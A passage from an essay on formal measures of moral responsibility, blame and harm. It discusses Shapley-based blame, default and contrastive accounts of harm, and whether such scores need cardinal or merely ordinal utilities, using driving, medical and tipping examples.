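and the second's is $\tfrac12(0.2 - 0.12) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.6) = 0.24$. They add up to 0.88, which is how much the vehicles could have reduced the probability of a collision. The first vehicle is more responsible because it had the better chance of stopping.

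This measure, the degree of responsibility, is a share of lost value with a utility function that takes only two values. If we give a collision a utility of −1 and everything else 0, the loss is also 0.88. The first vehicle could have recovered 0.8 alone and the second 0.4, so the Shapley value of the loss is again 0.64 and 0.24. The two calculations always agree in this way because one measures what a group's conduct made unavoidable and the other measures what the group could have put right.

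Mu and Najib then define an agent's utility as its expected reward minus $\lambda$ times its degree of responsibility, where $\lambda$ measures how much reward the agent would give up to be less responsible. They prove that computing a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own, requires memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the model, although the time could still grow exponentially. The result covers outcomes defined as reaching or avoiding some state, such as a collision.

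Their worked equilibrium, in which the vehicles brake with probabilities 0.42 and 0.625, is hard to rely on because its formulas give both vehicles a responsibility of 0 when neither brakes, whereas their definition gives 0.64 and 0.24. A simpler calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose driving on is worth 3 units to each vehicle and a collision lowers their utility only through responsibility. If $\lambda$ is 3, neither brakes, and they collide. If $\lambda$ is 10, the first vehicle brakes, because braking removes 0.64 of its responsibility, worth 6.4 units. The second still drives on, because braking when the first also brakes would reduce its responsibility by only 0.08. The probability of a collision is then 0.2. The second vehicle brakes only if $\lambda$ is more than 37.5, and the probability then falls to 0.12.

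A large $\lambda$ does not always prevent disaster. In the disaster version of the game with acts 0, 1 and 2, both agents playing 0 is an equilibrium if playing 2 would cost either agent more than $\lambda/2$ and playing 0 or 1 costs nothing. When both play 0, disaster is certain and each has a degree of responsibility of 0.5. Either could reduce the probability of disaster to 0.55 by switching to 1, at no cost, but this would raise that agent's degree of responsibility to 0.55.

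## Harm and the choice of a point of comparison

A responsibility measure compares what happened with something that did not happen. Triantafyllou and colleagues compare a group's conduct with the best joint plan, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare an act with each of its alternatives. Other points of comparison can give very different results.

Suppose a clinic's treatment leaves a patient's health at 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. The best treatment would have left it at 9, the usual one at 7, and no treatment at 2. The result is 3 points worse than the best treatment, 1 point worse than the usual one, and 4 points better than no treatment. If we instead compare her health with a fixed level, such as 5 for tolerable health, she has no complaint. The medical facts are the same in every comparison, so to choose one we have to decide what the clinic owed her, which is a moral question.

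### The best alternative

The blameworthiness formula takes the highest score over all the alternatives, so it sets a maximising standard that is very demanding. A person scores 0 for a bad outcome only if nothing else she could have done would have made it less likely.

Suppose Ruth runs into a burning house and carries out one of two children. Going back would give the other child an even chance of survival, at a cost to Ruth of 60, and $N$ is 100. She stays outside and the child dies. Her score for the death is $0.5 \times 40/100 = 0.2$, while a neighbour who was too frail to enter the house scores 0. Most people would say that going back was supererogatory, meaning good but beyond Ruth's duty. The formula cannot represent such acts, because it blames Ruth for anything short of the most she could have done.

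Ignoring low scores would not solve the problem. Someone who carelessly exposes a stranger to a 0.1 risk of death, when they could have avoided doing so without any sacrifice, scores only 0.1, so any cut-off that clears Ruth would clear this person too.

Comparing Ruth with someone who does nothing would clear her, but it would also clear Jonas, who stood still when he could have pulled a handbrake without losing anything. Comparing their conduct with what is normal gives a more plausible answer in both cases, as long as most people would have pulled the brake. But it would clear Jonas again in a town where nobody helps strangers. The best alternative does not depend on local habits, which is probably the strongest argument for using it as the point of comparison.

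### Praise and the default act

As we saw, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure praise against a default act, $a_0$, so that Bob earns no credit for not shooting Tom. They also want costlier acts to earn more praise, up to a maximum of 1. Their printed formula overshoots this maximum, because its cost term is at least 1 for any act that costs as much as the default. A version that fits their description is

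$$pw(a,\varphi) = \delta + (1-\delta)\,\frac{c(a) - c(a_0)}{K}$$

Here $\delta$ is how much more likely the good outcome is under the act than under the default, and $K$ is a constant larger than any extra cost. The formula applies to acts that cost at least as much as the default.

If Marta drives her van into the trailer's path while Jonas stands still, $\delta$ is 0.9 and the extra cost is 6. With $K = 10$, her score is 0.96. If Jonas pulls the brake instead, he scores 0.5. But if Jonas is the slipway's attendant, we expect him to pull the brake, so pulling it becomes the default and he scores 0.

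Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add two restrictions. First, they count only the cost of the least costly act that would have worked at least as well, so Marta would score only 0.9 if she could have pressed a button at no cost with the same chance of success. Second, an agent earns no praise for an unintended good outcome, although he can be to blame for an unintended bad one.

### A default level of welfare

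Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility instead of a default act. On their definition, an act harms a person if it leaves the person below the default utility and doing it rather than some alternative caused the actual outcome rather than a better one. They call the account contrastive because it always specifies the better outcome.

The default lets the definition distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. If the default is that Robin has no clubs, the definition also implies that Batman did not harm him. Now suppose Batman is a professional golfer, Robin is his caddy, and Batman has bought him clubs at the start of every season. The default is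 then plausibly that Robin gets a new set, so Batman harms him by keeping the clubs.

The contrastive outcome is needed because the default may be unattainable. For some diseases, even successful surgery brings only temporary relief. If the default is good health, the patient is still below it after surgery, but the surgeon has not harmed her, because no alternative would have been better.

Disputes about harm can also be disputes about which alternatives existed. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead and steers into the safety fence, which injures its driver, Bob, less badly than a collision would have. The manufacturer says that the car could only hit the fence or do nothing. Bob says that it could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. Under their definition, Bob is harmed either way, because we can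 hold fixed the fact that he did not hit the stationary car. What they call strict harm requires that the alternative would not really have turned out worse, so Bob is strictly harmed only if alerting him counts as an alternative.

Ordinal utilities are enough to decide whether an act did harm, as long as the default is ranked along with the outcomes, but measuring how much harm it did requires cardinal utilities.

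### The size of a harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure harm as the gap between the actual utility and either the default or the contrastive outcome's utility, whichever is lower:

$$h = \max\bigl(0,\; \min(d, u(o')) - u(o)\bigr)$$

Here $o$ is the actual outcome, $o'$ the contrastive outcome and $d$ the default utility. If several contrasts are possible, the largest result counts.

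In their example, Alice's restaurant bill is $100, and the waiter's utility is the tip in dollars divided by 100. A 20 per cent tip is customary, so the default $d$ is 0.2. Alice has only $5 in cash and cannot tip any other way. If she leaves all of it, she does the waiter no harm, although his utility of 0.05 is far below the default. If she leaves $1, the harm is $0.05 - 0.01 = 0.04$.

Now give Alice $30. The harm she does depends on both the tip and the default:

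| Tip | Default 0 | Default 0.1 | Default 0.2 | Default 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| $10 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| $20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| $30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The waiter receives the same money in every cell of a row, but the harm depends on the default. A $10 tip does no harm where customers do not usually tip, and harms him by 0.1 where 20 per cent is customary. If the default is high enough, such as 1, the best Alice can do is always below it, so giving anything less than all her cash harms the waiter, as it would under the maximising standard.

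To allow for generosity, Beckers and colleagues suggest replacing the single default with an interval. If guests at a child's birthday party are expected to bring a gift worth between $15 and $20, a cheaper gift is a harm, a more expensive one is a benefit, and anything in between is neither. The interval leaves room for acts beyond duty, whereas many cost-benefit analyses do not, because they count every forgone gain as a loss.

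The default can also change which act does the least harm. Suppose medication keeps a patient stable, at a utility of 0.5, while surgery cures her with probability 0.9, at a utility of 1, and otherwise kills her, at a utility of 0. If the default is full health, the formula gives an expected harm of 0.45 for medication, because surgery would have cured her nine times in ten, and 0.05 for surgery. If the default is 0.5 because she has got used to the medication, medication does no harm and surgery still has an expected harm of 0.05. Beckers and colleagues also find this reversal, but their figures under the first default are 0.5 for medication and 0.1 for surgery, which ignore what the other option would have achieved.

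They offer no general method for choosing a default. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which adopts their definition for use in safety specifications, describes the default as the expected or "normal" utility. But what we expect to happen can differ from what we are entitled to expect. If restaurants in some town routinely keep their waiters' tips, a waiter there can predict that he will get no tips, but we would still want to say that his restaurant harms him.

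### Adding harms up

When the result of an act is uncertain, we can use the expected harm, as we did for surgery. Beckers and colleagues think this sometimes conflicts with how people judge risk. In their example, driving at the speed limit carries a one in a million risk of death per trip, and driving at 80 per cent of the limit halves that risk. A fast, safe trip has a utility of 1, a slower safe trip 0.9, and a fatal crash −1,000,000. With a default of 1, the expected harm is about 0.5 for driving at the limit and 0.1 for driving more slowly, yet most people prefer to drive at the limit.

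They therefore apply a weighting function to the probabilities. If the function treats one in two million as 0, driving at the limit has no expected harm and becomes the better choice. This describes drivers' attitudes, but it is a poor guide for a car manufacturer. Over a billion trips, we would expect about 1,000 deaths at the limit and 500 at the lower speed. The result also depends on how finely the modeller divides the causal settings, because the function counts a sizeable risk as 0 if it is split into enough tiny ones.

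The obvious way to combine harms to several people is to add them. Suppose five patients will die without transplants, and a hospital could save them by killing Billy, a healthy passer-by, for his organs. Beckers and colleagues measure harm against a default in which everyone continues in their current state of health. Killing Billy then harms one person, and leaving him alone harms nobody. But if the default is good health for all six, leaving him alone harms five people, so adding up the harms supports sparing Billy only because of the default chosen.

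They also suggest adding a penalty when the average harm to a group chosen in advance exceeds the population's average by more than a set amount. A policy that harms 1,000 people out of 100,000 would then count as worse if all 1,000 were poor and from one ethnic minority than if they were selected at random.

These steps require different things of the utilities:

| Question | What the utilities must provide |
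|---|---|
| Did the act harm this person? | An order that includes the default |
| How much did it harm this person? | Differences that we can compare in size |
| What is the expected or weighted harm to this person? | Differences that we can compare in size |
| What is the total harm, or a group's average harm? | Differences in a unit shared by everyone |

The last row requires more than cardinal utility. Suppose one policy harms Ann by 3 and another harms Ben by 4. Cardinal utility allows a change of unit for Ann alone. Doubling all of her utilities raises her harm to 6 and reverses the ranking of the policies. The choice of zero points does not affect the ranking, because each harm is a difference between two utilities of the same person.

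### A default act for harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, keep a default act, $\bar a$. If $U_a$ is the person's utility under act $a$ and $U_{\bar a}$ is what it would have been under the default in the same setting, the expected harm is

$$h(a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\; U_{\bar a} - U_a)\bigr]$$

The expected benefit is defined in the same way, with the two utilities swapped. Benefit minus harm equals the difference in expected utility between the act and the default, so someone who maximises expected utility will accept any harm that brings a slightly larger benefit. Richens and colleagues instead propose maximising expected utility minus $\lambda h(a)$, where $\lambda$ measures aversion to harm.

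They motivate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, while Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the rest. Either way, 80 per cent survive. Treatment 1 never kills anyone, so its harm is 0. Half of those killed by Treatment 2 would have recovered untreated, so its harm is 0.1. Its benefit is also larger, 0.4 compared with 0.3, so the two treatments have the same expected utility. With any positive $\lambda$, Treatment 1 ranks higher, which matches doctors' preference.

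Harm aversion can also affect the choice of dose. Using a model fitted to trials of the drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that setting $\lambda$ to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. A lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90 per cent while giving up only 2 per cent of the drug's effect.

Richens and colleagues also prove, under mild conditions, that no objective based only on acts and outcomes can avoid needless harm in every environment. For any such objective, some change in how acts lead to outcomes would cause an agent following it to choose an act that does more harm than another without doing more good. This is a problem for consequentialists who look only at which outcome occurred, since harm also depends on what would have happened otherwise. But the proof uses the paper's own definition of harm, which others dispute.

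Beckers and colleagues give the same treatments harms of 0.16 and 0.2. They take being cured as the default and compare each treatment with all the alternatives. Treatment 1 fails to save 20 per cent of patients, and Treatment 2 would have saved four-fifths of those, so Treatment 1 has a harm of 0.16. Treatment 2 has a harm of 0.2 because it causes every death that follows it. Richens and colleagues reply that this confuses a less effective medicine with a harmful one, since we usually judge a medicine's harms against a placebo.

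Beckers and colleagues object in turn that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody does no harm, so leaving patients untreated would be preferable to Treatment 2. This follows if the hospital's only aim is to minimise harm. Under Richens and colleagues' rule, however, Treatment 2 is worth $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$ and no treatment is worth 0.5, so the objection applies only to a very cautious hospital, one with $\lambda$ above 3.

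Another objection is that the default act can never do harm. A doctor may prescribe the standard drug and set off a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. According to Beckers and colleagues, the doctor clearly harmed the patient, but if prescribing the drug is the default, the harm score is 0. Richens and colleagues reply that an act is trivially harmless compared with itself, and that here we should compare the drug with no treatment. This works, but the default then has to change with the question. The default also depends on the question in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets (2024)*, where it is a human expert working without the system. The system can therefore do harm only in cases the expert would have got right alone. Someone who had been promised the system's help might prefer another default.

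Richens and colleagues give their own counterexamples to the definition with a default utility. In one, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. Had the officer tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. The definition lets us hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter did not fire, so it counts the officer as harming the soldier, even though the officer could not have saved him.

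In another of their cases, Bob has $1, Alice steals $50 from him through his credit card, and Eve gives him $50 out of pity. If the default is the $1 he started with, Bob does not end up below it, so Alice's theft did no harm. The default would have to be at least $51, more than Bob ever had, for the full $50 to count as harm. Richens and colleagues get the right answer by ignoring the theft's effect on Eve. But they let the modeller decide which effects to ignore, and Beckers and colleagues complain that this gives the modeller too much freedom to tailor the result.

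### A baseline that moves

In medicine, the natural default is often the current standard treatment, which changes when doctors adopt a better one. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show how this can go wrong. They rank six outcomes of tuberculosis from worst to best: death (1), extensively drug-resistant disease (2), multiple-drug-resistant disease (3), latent disease (4), cure with side effects (5) and cure without them (6). Their three hypothetical treatments have these results:

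| Treatment | Results | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 at rank 1, 5/6 at rank 4 | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 at rank 2, 1/2 at rank 5 | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 at rank 3, 1/6 at rank 6 | 3.5 |

Suppose doctors adopt a new treatment whenever it is at least as likely to help a patient as to harm one, compared with the current standard. At least half of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. The doctors therefore switch from nothing to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, even though at least two-thirds of patients would do worse on weak antibiotics than on nothing.

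Keeping no treatment as the baseline throughout would prevent the cycle. If a patient's responses to the treatments are independent, strong antibiotics make 5/12 of patients worse off than no treatment would, and weak ones make 25/36 worse off, so the doctors would not make the second switch. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare expected utilities, which cannot produce a cycle. With the ranks as utilities, all three treatments tie, but other utilities that keep the six outcomes in the same order can break the tie. If death counts as −5 instead of 1, no treatment falls to 2.5 and becomes the worst option. If a cure without side effects counts as 12 instead of 6, weak antibiotics rise to 4.5 and become the best.

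## Cardinal or ordinal utilities

The tie between the three tuberculosis treatments disappeared when the numbers were changed in a way that kept the outcomes in order. We can test claims about blame the same way. A claim computed from utilities is meaningful only if it has the same truth value under every change of the numbers that their scale permits. Cardinal utilities permit changes of unit and zero, while ordinal utilities permit any change that preserves order, so fewer claims pass the test when utilities are ordinal.

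### Two verdicts under rescaling

In the earlier example, A and B stood by when A could have prevented an injury by wrecking her van and B by cutting a hand. With costs of 6 and 1 and $N = 10$, A scores 0.36 and B scores 0.45. If we double every utility and add 5, the costs become 12 and 2, because a cost is a difference between two utilities and the added 5 cancels. If $N$ also doubles to 20, both scores stay the same.

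If we halve the utilities but leave $N$ unchanged, the costs become 3 and 0.5, A scores 0.63, B scores 0.475, and their ranking reverses. $N$ is an amount of utility, so it has to be rescaled when the unit changes.

Changing the utilities can change the scores even if the order of the outcomes stays the same. The outcomes were worth 0 for no loss, −1 for a cut hand, −6 for a wrecked van, −10 for the injury, −11 for the injury and a cut hand, and −16 for the injury and a wrecked van. Changing −6 to −2 and −16 to −12 keeps all six in the same order, but wrecking the van now lowers utility by 2, so A scores $0.9 \times 8/10 = 0.72$ and B still scores 0.45. Adjusting $N$ would not prevent this here, because a modeller who set it equal to the badness of the injury would use 10 both before and after the change.

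The paradox about the improving agent also fails the test. In Triantafyllou and colleagues' two-agent game, the improving agent's Shapley blame rose from 1 to 1.1 when the middle reward was 0.9, but fell from 1 to 0.9 when it was 1.1, although the rewards have the same order in both versions. In general, his blame rises only if the improvement covers less than half the distance from the worst reward to the best, and an ordinal scale has no halfway point. The impossibility theorem still holds, because it takes the rewards as cardinal and needs only one game as a counterexample. But someone who knows only the order of the rewards cannot tell whether two agents are in a game that produces the paradox.

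| Claim | New unit and zero | Order-preserving rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| A deserves some blame | holds | holds |
| B is more to blame than A | holds if $N$ changes too | can fail |
| A's score is 0.36 | holds if $N$ changes too | can fail |
| The improving agent's blame rises by 10 per cent | holds | can fail |
| The improving agent's blame rises to 1.1 | can fail | can fail |
| After his improvement, the other agent has no blame | holds | holds |

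Even with cardinal utilities, the figure of 1.1 depends on the scale chosen for the rewards, because Shapley blame is an amount of reward. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 changes it to 11. The other agent's blame stays at zero however the rewards are transformed, because her choice no longer affects the reward.

### Utilities from gambles

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), showed how to get cardinal utilities from preferences alone. Offer an assessor a choice between losing the van for certain and a gamble that brings the injury with probability $p$ and otherwise no loss at all. If $p$ is tiny, she takes the gamble. If $p$ is close to 1, she gives up the van. Somewhere in between she is indifferent, say at 0.6. If we give no loss a utility of 0 and the injury −10, the van's utility has to be

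$$u(\text{van}) = 0.6 \times (-10) + 0.4 \times 0 = -6$$

A cut hand is worth −1 if she is indifferent between a cut hand for certain and a 0.1 chance of the injury. Losing the van as well is worse than the injury alone, so the injury serves as the certain option in the next comparison. If she is indifferent between the injury for certain and a 0.625 chance of both losses, the two losses together are worth −16, because $0.625 \times (-16) = -10$.

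The values 0 and −10 were arbitrary, but her answers determined the rest. An assessor who values the van at −2 would be indifferent between losing it and a 0.2 risk to the swimmer's leg. The rescaling that reversed the ranking of A and B was therefore a substantive change, because it altered how much risk to a swimmer's leg she would accept to save a van.

The method works for anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms, which modern textbooks usually state as follows:

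- Completeness: given any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$, she prefers $x$ to $z$.
- Continuity: if $y$ lies between $x$ and $z$ in her ranking, some gamble between $x$ and $z$ is exactly as good as $y$.
- Independence: if she prefers $x$ to $y$, she also prefers a chance of $x$ to the same chance of $y$, when the rest of the gamble is the same.

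The theorem is that such a person ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function, and that any two functions that give this ranking differ only in their unit and zero point. Continuity guarantees that a point of indifference exists, and independence guarantees that different gambles lead to consistent utilities.

### Why blame seems to need them

Helping someone usually involves risk, and ranking outcomes is not enough to compare risky sacrifices. Suppose one bystander would have had a 0.25 chance of wrecking a van by helping, and another would certainly have cut a hand. If wrecking the van is a loss of 6 and cutting the hand a loss of 1, the expected losses are 1.5 and 1, so the first bystander had the better excuse for not helping. If wrecking the van is instead a loss of 2, it is still the worse outcome, but its expected loss falls to 0.5 and the second bystander had the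 better excuse.

Trade-offs also require cardinal utilities. To decide whether A's better chance of preventing the injury outweighs her greater cost, we have to say how much cost a given chance is worth. As we saw, dividing a group's lost value requires cardinal utilities too, and a threshold avoids them only by treating many different outcomes as equally bad.

Defenders of cardinal utility can add that people make these judgements all the time. Someone who drives to the shop to save ten minutes accepts a small risk of killing a pedestrian, without finding the comparison impossible. On this view, von Neumann and Morgenstern only write down what is already implicit in such choices. I think this is a strong argument about how people choose, but a blame formula uses the numbers to measure blame.

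### Gambles and moral weight

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi used such utilities to argue for utilitarianism. Suppose everyone's preferences and an impartial observer's preferences satisfy the axioms, and the observer is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone else is. Harsanyi proved that the observer must then rank gambles by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities.

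Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that these utilities represent how people rank gambles, which does not make them a measure of how well off people are. John Weymark made the objection precise in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen Debate on Utility* (1991). We can stretch a utility function in any way that keeps its order, and it will still represent the same preferences as long as we change the rule for evaluating gambles to match. The version that works with simple averages is convenient, but the axioms are no reason to think it measures welfare.

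Suppose the assessor dislikes sure losses so much that she will gamble recklessly to avoid them. Her indifference at 0.6 then overstates how heavy a burden the loss of the van would be. On the scale that matters morally, the burden might be 3, with the cut hand still at 1 and the injury at 10. A then scores 0.63 and B 0.45, which reverses the original ranking. She would make the same choices whether she averages the numbers 1, 6 and 10 or converts a burden of 3 into 6 before averaging, so offering her more gambles will not show whether 3 or 6 belongs in a formula for excusing people.

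Harsanyi answered that the risks people will take for something normally show how much it matters to them. That seems right as a rough guide, but with $N = 10$ the ranking of A and B depends on whether the van's burden is above or below 5, and a rough guide may not be precise enough to settle that.

People's choices also violate the axioms. In an example by Maurice Allais (1953), many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. If we set the utility of winning nothing to 0, the first preference requires $0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5)$ and the second requires the opposite. The utilities we infer for such a person therefore depend on which gambles we offer. If the axioms are meant to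 describe rational preferences rather than actual ones, somebody has to decide how to correct the assessor's answers.

### One person's utilities and another's

A's and B's blameworthiness scores can be compared fairly only if A's $N$ and B's $N$ stand for equally large sacrifices. The formula therefore still requires comparing people's utilities, even though it divides a cost by $N$ and the unit cancels.

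We could try to secure this by setting each person's $N$ to the value they place on some standard loss, such as losing a leg. Suppose A values her van at 6 and her leg at 10, which gives a score of 0.36. If she valued her leg at 20 because she was more afraid of losing it, with the van still at 6, her score would be 0.63. That fear would make her more to blame for standing by, even though her leg was never at risk.

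Lionel Robbins argued in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that no observation can show whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. Harsanyi thought that we make such comparisons by imagining ourselves in the other person's place, with their tastes. Complete scepticism about these comparisons is hard to take seriously. Hardly anyone doubts that a crushed finger is a greater loss to a pianist than to a singer, though it is much harder to say how many times greater.

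A group's score depends on how its members' utilities are scaled relative to one another. Friedenberg and Halpern count both the cost of coordinating on a plan and the expected cost of what the members then do, so they add up the costs of different people. Suppose either of two fishermen could certainly have saved their lake, the first by selling his boat, at a cost of 8, or the second by working nights all year, at a cost of 10. With $N = 20$, the group scores 0.6 because selling the boat was the less costly option. If we double the first fisherman's utilities, selling the boat costs 16, working nights becomes the less costly option, and the group scores 0.5. We cannot undo this by adjusting $N$, because the two fishermen share the same $N$.

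An assessor could put the boat and the nights on one scale by answering questions about gambles that involve both. But her answers would measure how much she cares about each man's loss, which may differ from how large the losses are. Triantafyllou and colleagues do not face this problem because all their agents share a reward function. This is reasonable for machines built to do one job together, but somebody has to construct a shared function before the measure can be applied to people.

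### Losses without a common scale

Suppose one man could have kept a flood out of his neighbour's house only by missing his daughter's wedding, and another could have done so only by letting his late parents' letters wash away. An assessor may be unable to say which loss is greater. If the two were equal, adding one old postcard to the letters would make them the greater loss. If she still cannot say which is greater after the postcard is added, she does not regard the original losses as equal either, and her ranking violates completeness. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treats this resistance to small improvements as the mark of incommensurable options.

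A sceptic can reply that one loss is in fact greater and the agent is merely unsure which. In either case, the blame formula can't be applied, because it requires a number for each loss and the agent can't provide them.

Continuity can also fail when someone gives one value strict priority over another, for example by holding that no sacrifice of property could be as bad as the slightest risk to a life. Few people live that way, since most accept small risks to their lives for minor conveniences, but strict priority is more plausible for some moral duties. A real-valued utility function that satisfies continuity cannot represent such a priority. Friedenberg and Halpern compare a group's conduct only with plans of finite cost, so a modeller could assign an infinite cost to a sacrifice that nobody may demand. The group would then never be to blame for refusing it, however much good it would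 have done.

### The man who loves his shoes

A man who will not wade into a pond to save a drowning stranger gets a lower score the more he values his shoes, as does the agent who saved George to spare his new shoes. If wading in was certain to save the stranger and $N = 12$, the man scores 0.958 when he values his shoes at 0.5 and 0.125 when he values them at 10.5.

If he values the stranger's life at 10, he would rather let the stranger die for certain than accept a 96 per cent chance of ruined shoes, and his preferences may still satisfy every axiom. His low score also passes the invariance test, and Sen's objection does not help, because the shoes may really matter to him that much. They should not matter that much, and measuring his utilities more precisely would not correct the score.

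Suppose he values the shoes at 9.5 instead. By his own standards he should now wade in, but he is lazy and walks on. He still scores only 0.208.

The man's own utilities are still useful for working out what he intended. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention, we ask what he would have done if his shoes had been safe either way. He would have waded in, since that gives him 0 instead of −10, so he walks on to keep his shoes dry. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner likewise conclude that the agent in their version of the story intends to protect his shoes, provided we compare his act with the morally better one. It seems sensible to use his own utilities to identify his intention, and a more reasonable person's to decide how far protecting his shoes excuses him.

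### What order alone can settle

Some comparisons don't require cardinal utilities. If A could have reduced the probability of harm by at least as much as B, at no greater cost, then A's score is at least as high as B's, because both factors in the formula are at least as large for A. This is true whatever numbers we assign to the costs and whatever shared $N$ we choose. With several alternatives, the result holds if, for each thing B could have done, A could have done something at least as effective and no more costly.

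The order of the outcomes determines the order of the costs only if both sacrifices start from the same situation. Suppose one person was injured in A's case and two in B's. A's cost is the drop in utility from an outcome with one injury, and B's is the drop from an outcome with two. An ordinal scale does not allow us to compare the sizes of drops from different starting points.

Risky costs are sometimes comparable too. Suppose helping would have given A a 0.1 chance of wrecking a van, and B the same chance plus a 0.3 chance of a cut hand. A's expected cost is lower whatever numbers we assign to the two outcomes, as long as both count as losses. More generally, A's expected cost is no higher than B's if, for every level of loss, A was no more likely than B to suffer a loss at least that bad.

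This rule can't compare our original A and B, because A had both the larger effect and the larger cost. If effects and costs were unrelated, the rule would settle about half of all comparisons between two people. In practice it would probably settle fewer, because more effective help often has a higher cost.

### Partly known utilities

Comparing blame may require more than a bare order of outcomes but less than an exact utility function. Suppose the assessor is sure that she would accept a 0.4 chance of the injury to save the van but would refuse a 0.7 chance. The disutility of losing the van is then between 4 and 7, and with $N = 10$ A scores between 0.27 and 0.54. B's score of 0.45 lies inside that range, so we cannot yet rank them. One more question may be enough. If she would also accept a 0.5 chance, the disutility is at least 5, and A cannot be more to blame than B.

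In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen proposed something similar for comparing utilities between people. We allow a range of exchange rates between two people's utilities, rather than a single rate, and accept only the conclusions that hold for every rate in the range. If one unit of the first fisherman's utility is worth between 1 and 1.2 units of the second's, selling the boat loses between 8 and 9.6 units. It is still the option that loses less, and the group's score is between 0.52 and 0.6.

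Ranges make it harder to divide a group's whole loss among its members. Suppose the van on the slipway is worth between 3 and 6. At 3, the Shapley value gives Marta 3.75 and Jonas 2.75. At 6, it gives her 1.5 and him 3.5. Triantafyllou and colleagues use a cautious rule for uncertain policies that gives each person the lowest possible score. Applied here, it gives Marta 1.5 and Jonas 2.75, a total of 4.25, although the group lost at least 5 on every valuation in the range. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that such under-blaming can encourage bad conduct, because the agents face smaller penalties.

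### What a score of 0.36 could mean

If everybody accepted the same exact utilities, we could read A's 0.36 as meaning that she is as much to blame as someone who could have reduced the probability of injury by 0.36 at no cost. This reading holds only if we accept that blame falls linearly as cost rises. The square root of the mitigation factor also runs from 1 for no extra cost towards 0 as the cost approaches $N$, but using it changes A's score to 0.57 and B's to 0.47, which reverses their ranking although the utilities and $N$ are the same. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner remark that their formula for praise could use other increasing functions of cost. If the choice of function is equally open for blame, cardinal utilities are not enough to rank A and B.

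If scores only ranked people, we could not average them, as we saw with the committee votes. That would rule out a compromise that Heitzig and Hiller suggest, averaging two of their responsibility functions.

Dividing a group's score among its members also requires more than a ranking of group scores. Suppose that, in a group of three, Ann alone has a group score of 0.4 and Ben alone has 0.2, while Ann and Cy together have 0.7 and Ben and Cy together have 0.85. Under Friedenberg and Halpern's method, Ann's Shapley share is larger than Ben's by $\tfrac12(0.2 - 0.15) = 0.025$. Squaring all the group scores preserves their order but makes Ben's share larger than Ann's by about 0.056.

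Philosophers who write about degrees of blameworthiness mostly ask what makes one person more to blame than another. Dana Nelkin, in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness* (2016), argues that the answer depends partly on how difficult it was to act well and how much sacrifice that required. This fits the mitigation factor, since Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count effort and emotional strain as costs. D. Justin Coates and Philip Swenson, in *Reasons-Responsiveness and Degrees of Responsibility* (2013), instead base degrees of responsibility on how well people can recognise reasons and act on them. Nelkin replies that even a fine-grained measure of that ability would not capture difficulty.

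Suppose two nurses see the same patient struggling to breathe, hold the same beliefs and would lose equally little by helping, but one is at the end of a thirty-hour shift and can barely act on what she sees. Coates and Swenson could say that the exhausted nurse is less responsible. The formula gives both nurses the same score unless the modeller counts exhaustion as part of what she would lose by helping, which would treat an impaired ability as a sacrifice.

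Both accounts make sense of "more to blame", but it is less clear that either makes sense of "twice as much to blame". A court that set fines in proportion to the scores would need such ratios to be meaningful. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that their "blameworthy" may be closer to what others call "responsible", and Friedenberg and Halpern say that their notion matches at best one of the ways people use the word "blame".

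## Judging by outcomes, by rules or by both

Every measure described so far scores people by how their conduct affected outcomes, or could have affected them. But we also blame people for breaking rules, and judging by rules may put more blame on a different person. Triantafyllou and colleagues give the example of a crash at a junction between two drivers, here called Nora, who is heading north, and Emil, who is heading east. Both are driving below the speed limit. Emil runs a stop sign, but nothing he could have done would have avoided the crash. Nora has broken no rule, but she would very probably have avoided the crash by speeding.

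Stopping at the stop sign would not have helped, perhaps because the stop line is so badly placed that a car waiting behind it sticks out into the junction, where Nora would have hit it anyway. If she had been speeding, she would have passed before Emil arrived.

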